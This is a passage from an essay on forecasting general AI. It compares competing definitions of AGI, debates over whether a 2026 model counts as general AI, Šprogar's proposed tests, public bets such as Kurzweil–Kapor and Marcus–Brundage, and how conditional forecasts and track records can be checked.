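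Their simpler remedy for the influence of famous names is to imagine that someone else, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the forecast. If it then seems less convincing, the reader was trusting the author rather than the argument.

### Four definitions of general AI

A forecast of general AI needs thresholds for everything people can do, not just for a single task such as processing invoices. Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds.

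The weaker of Metaculus's two questions once used the name AGI without qualification. Under the older wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense;
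- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February that AI had met all of these conditions except the Atari game. But he credited the conversation to GPT-4.5, the pronouns to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4. Metaculus requires one unified system to meet all the conditions, so successes by three different models don't count as three conditions met.

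Metaculus's stronger question is harder in most respects. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists the criteria. A system must pass the two-hour Turing test, in which judges can send images and audio, assemble the model car, solve 90 percent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and average 90 percent on MMLU, with at least 75 percent in every subject. Metaculus forecasters expect a system that meets the stronger criteria more than four years after one that meets the weaker criteria, and newspapers could report either date as Metaculus's forecast for general AI.

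The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work but sets a higher standard for all other work, where a machine has to outperform nine out of ten professionals.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent of the total. The abilities include mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and storing long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

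Three imaginary systems show how far apart the definitions are:

| Imaginary system | Metaculus, weaker | Metaculus, stronger | Forecasting Research Institute | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms nearly every professional at desk work but can't control a robot | Probably passes | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
| Meets all of Metaculus's criteria but forgets each day's work overnight | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
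| Equals a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, but no expert | Probably passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A well-educated adult fails Metaculus's stronger test because few people know enough law, medicine and physics to average 90 percent on MMLU.

The rules for settling the question can matter as much as the criteria. Metaculus will accept a public demonstration, a majority vote by the question's author and two experts, or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, which they have an obvious interest in making. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles Metaculus's stronger question will not seem like general AI to the market's creator. Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

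### Is GPT-6 Astra general AI?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of general AI to "about this time". A survey in 2028 could check this forecast, since it is about what people will think. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step work. To apply the charter's definition, someone would have to compare scores like these with those of people doing the same work.

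Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition and no further evidence. According to Fortune (2026), Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reports that Huang had made the same announcement in March. He pointed that time to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). If general AI arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it in September. But because Huang never said what he meant by AGI, it's hard to say that either announcement was wrong.

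Astra earned its most famous score on ARC Prize's games, but the organization declined to call Astra general AI. Its cofounder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

The consultancy Forrester did better than Huang, because it had published a definition of general AI thirteen months before Astra's launch. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets that definition. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts looked at learning, collaboration and tool building. They acknowledge that they saw Astra learn only within a single session, that it still collaborates unreliably, and that it needs close supervision. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, reviewed the published evidence and found that it did not yet show general AI. The society distinguished abilities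 that Astra lacks from abilities that nobody has tested.

Forrester and the AGI Society disagree more about which abilities count than about what Astra can do. A system under close supervision can meet Forrester's definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy. If Astra keeps nothing from one session to the next, it can't get a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, however well it plays games. It would also struggle with the invoice test unless its notes made up for what it forgot.

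Anyone can check Forrester's verdict by comparing Astra with a definition fixed in advance, though the definition may still be a poor one. A forecaster who set a low standard in 2025 could apply it honestly and still announce general AI long before most people would agree that it had arrived.

### Tests that general AI would have to pass

A forecaster can name something general AI must be able to do without defining general AI completely. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus argued in December 2024 that success on ARC-AGI was at most necessary for general AI and certainly not sufficient. A test of a necessary condition can show that a system isn't general AI, but a system that passes might still lack something else.

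Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve such conditions. In each of his tests, a system receives a stream of ten-bit signals and has to predict the next one without knowing what any of them mean. In one test, a bit comes on every seventh step. The system must learn this rhythm and then adjust when the bit starts coming on every eighth step. In another, it sees patterns that move one place to the right and must apply this rule to a pattern it has never seen. Šprogar repeats each test that involves random signals 5,000 times, and the system must pass every time.

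He also built a learner from ordinary components, including a small neural network and a preference for explaining changes as shifts. After he adjusted it to fix its failures, it passed all twelve tests, although he says it isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. A pass is therefore evidence of intelligence only if the system's designers didn't know the tests.

There is a logical slip in his account. Šprogar writes that an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute his hypothesis. But his hypothesis is that every generally intelligent system meets them, or

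∀*a* (G(*a*) → M(*a*)),

where G(*a*) means that *a* is generally intelligent and M(*a*) that it meets the twelve requirements. An unintelligent system that meets them doesn't contradict this, just as a cat with four legs doesn't contradict "all dogs have four legs". Only an intelligent system that lacked one of them would.

Failing one of Šprogar's tests counts against a system only if general intelligence requires what the test measures. Adult humans may be generally intelligent and still fail the requirement of an uninformed start, because they bring a lifetime of knowledge to any new task. Šprogar replies that the condition plausibly holds when the brain begins to develop. He also accepts that another requirement, that every input leave a permanent trace, would take unlimited memory if read literally.

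The invoice test is on firmer ground, since most people would expect general AI to be able to learn a clerical job. If they are right, and someone would test such a machine, then

P(general AI by 2030) ≤ P(some system passes by 2030).

An advocate who sees a 60 percent chance that a system will pass the invoice test by a given date can't consistently give general AI an 80 percent chance by that date. The invoice forecast therefore sets an upper limit on the general AI forecast, even though passing the test would not show that general AI exists.

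### Bets and conditional forecasts

Some forecasters have bet money on their predictions. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000 for charity.

Under their rules, each of three judges holds separate two-hour text conversations with the computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then say which of the four they think are human and rank them from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

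Kurzweil and Kapor's bet is still open. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and a program has far more chances to make a mistake that reveals it is a machine in the bet's two-hour interviews. According to Manifold's *AGI When?*, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a computer would pass the bet's test before 2030 at about 88 percent when that market opened. The median forecast on a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029 in an October 2025 copy of the page.

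In the bet, Kurzweil accepted a definition of success for his 2029 forecast 27 years in advance, so he can't choose an easier one later. But the definition is an odd measure of intelligence. A machine might lose because it knew too much or typed too fast, even if it could do most office work, and one that won might still be unable to learn a job.

Marcus made a different bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job as a policy adviser at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three others are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.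 Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI must do at least one of those three for him to win.

If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that he chooses. On money alone, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is *p*, where

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.91.

He may have accepted for other reasons, such as publicity for the question, so we shouldn't assume that he was 91 percent sure. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that Marcus estimated in September 2026 that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and phrases like "Pulitzer-caliber" can be interpreted in many ways.

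A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if something else happens first. To be checkable, it needs resolution criteria for the condition as well as the result. For example, Metaculus has asked how many years after a computer passes the Loebner silver test general AI will be developed. In the October 2025 copy of the question, the median answer of 41 forecasters was 1.33 years. If Mollick is right that GPT-4.5 has passed such a test, that period had ended by the end of summer 2026, but if he is wrong, it hasn't started.

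Conditional forecasts can also expose inconsistencies. Suppose our advocate gives general AI a 70 percent chance by 2040 if some system passes the invoice test by 2030, and 20 percent if none does. Since she gives the test itself 60 percent, her overall probability must be

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If she tells an interviewer that general AI by 2040 is almost certain, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

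### Does a good record carry over?

Armstrong and colleagues list a good record and a willingness to make clear, falsifiable predictions among the few objective reasons for preferring one expert to another. But a record is evidence only for the kind of judgement that produced it. Someone who forecasts general AI from benchmark scores has to extend a trend and then decide what score would amount to general AI. A history of accurate benchmark forecasts tests only the first judgement, so two people with identical records could still disagree by fifty years about when general AI will arrive.

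The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more radical objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about the chance that AI will destroy humanity, but much of their argument applies to general AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar trips, but there are no similar cases for an event that has never happened and resembles nothing in the past. We also can't tell who is good at forecasting such an event. If one person gives general AI a 10 percent chance by 2030 and another gives it 30 percent, the outcome will barely help us choose between them, and skill at forecasting more ordinary events may not transfer.

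One reply is that people who disagree about general AI often also disagree about what will happen before then. Suppose our advocate gives a 70 percent chance that some system will pass in five of the firms by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives 20 percent. If it happens, the result favours the advocate by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the sceptic by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. Someone who began by thinking each equally likely to be right would then be 78 percent confident in the advocate or 73 percent confident in the sceptic, two years before the deadline. Several independent results of this kind would give stronger evidence about which of them is right.

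This works only if the two sides expect different results. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about extinction from AI and people who weren't, and asked them to find questions whose early answers would bring their views closer. Even the best questions were expected to narrow the gap only slightly. Many of the people who weren't worried also expected powerful AI, but thought it would arrive later or do less harm.

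Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a record of predicting benchmark scores cannot show that a probability for general AI is accurate. But a forecaster can build a more relevant record by also predicting the practical effects of systems that reach those scores. She might predict, for example, that a system that passes the invoice test will halve the time firms spend training and correcting their clerks. Someone who was repeatedly right about these effects would deserve more trust on general AI than someone who had been right only about scores.

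The four kinds of claim compare as follows, with learning on the job as the example:

| Claim | What would refute it | When | How much it says about general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated appeal: "a future algorithm will let machines learn on the job" | No observation | Never | A lot if it is true, but nobody can test it |
| Dated appeal: "a new algorithm will produce general AI by the end of 2030" | No general AI by then under a definition fixed in advance, or general AI without a new algorithm | At the deadline, or sooner if general AI arrives by known methods | The most, though only under the chosen definition |
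| Named ingredient: "no system will learn on the job unless its numbers change as it works" | One system that learns on the job while its numbers stay fixed | Whenever such a system appears, which may be never | Something about how to build it, if it has to learn on the job, but nothing about when |
| Benchmark forecast: "a system will pass in fifteen of the twenty firms by the end of 2030" | No system passing by then | At the deadline, with earlier results as a guide | Failure counts against general AI by that date, but success shows little |
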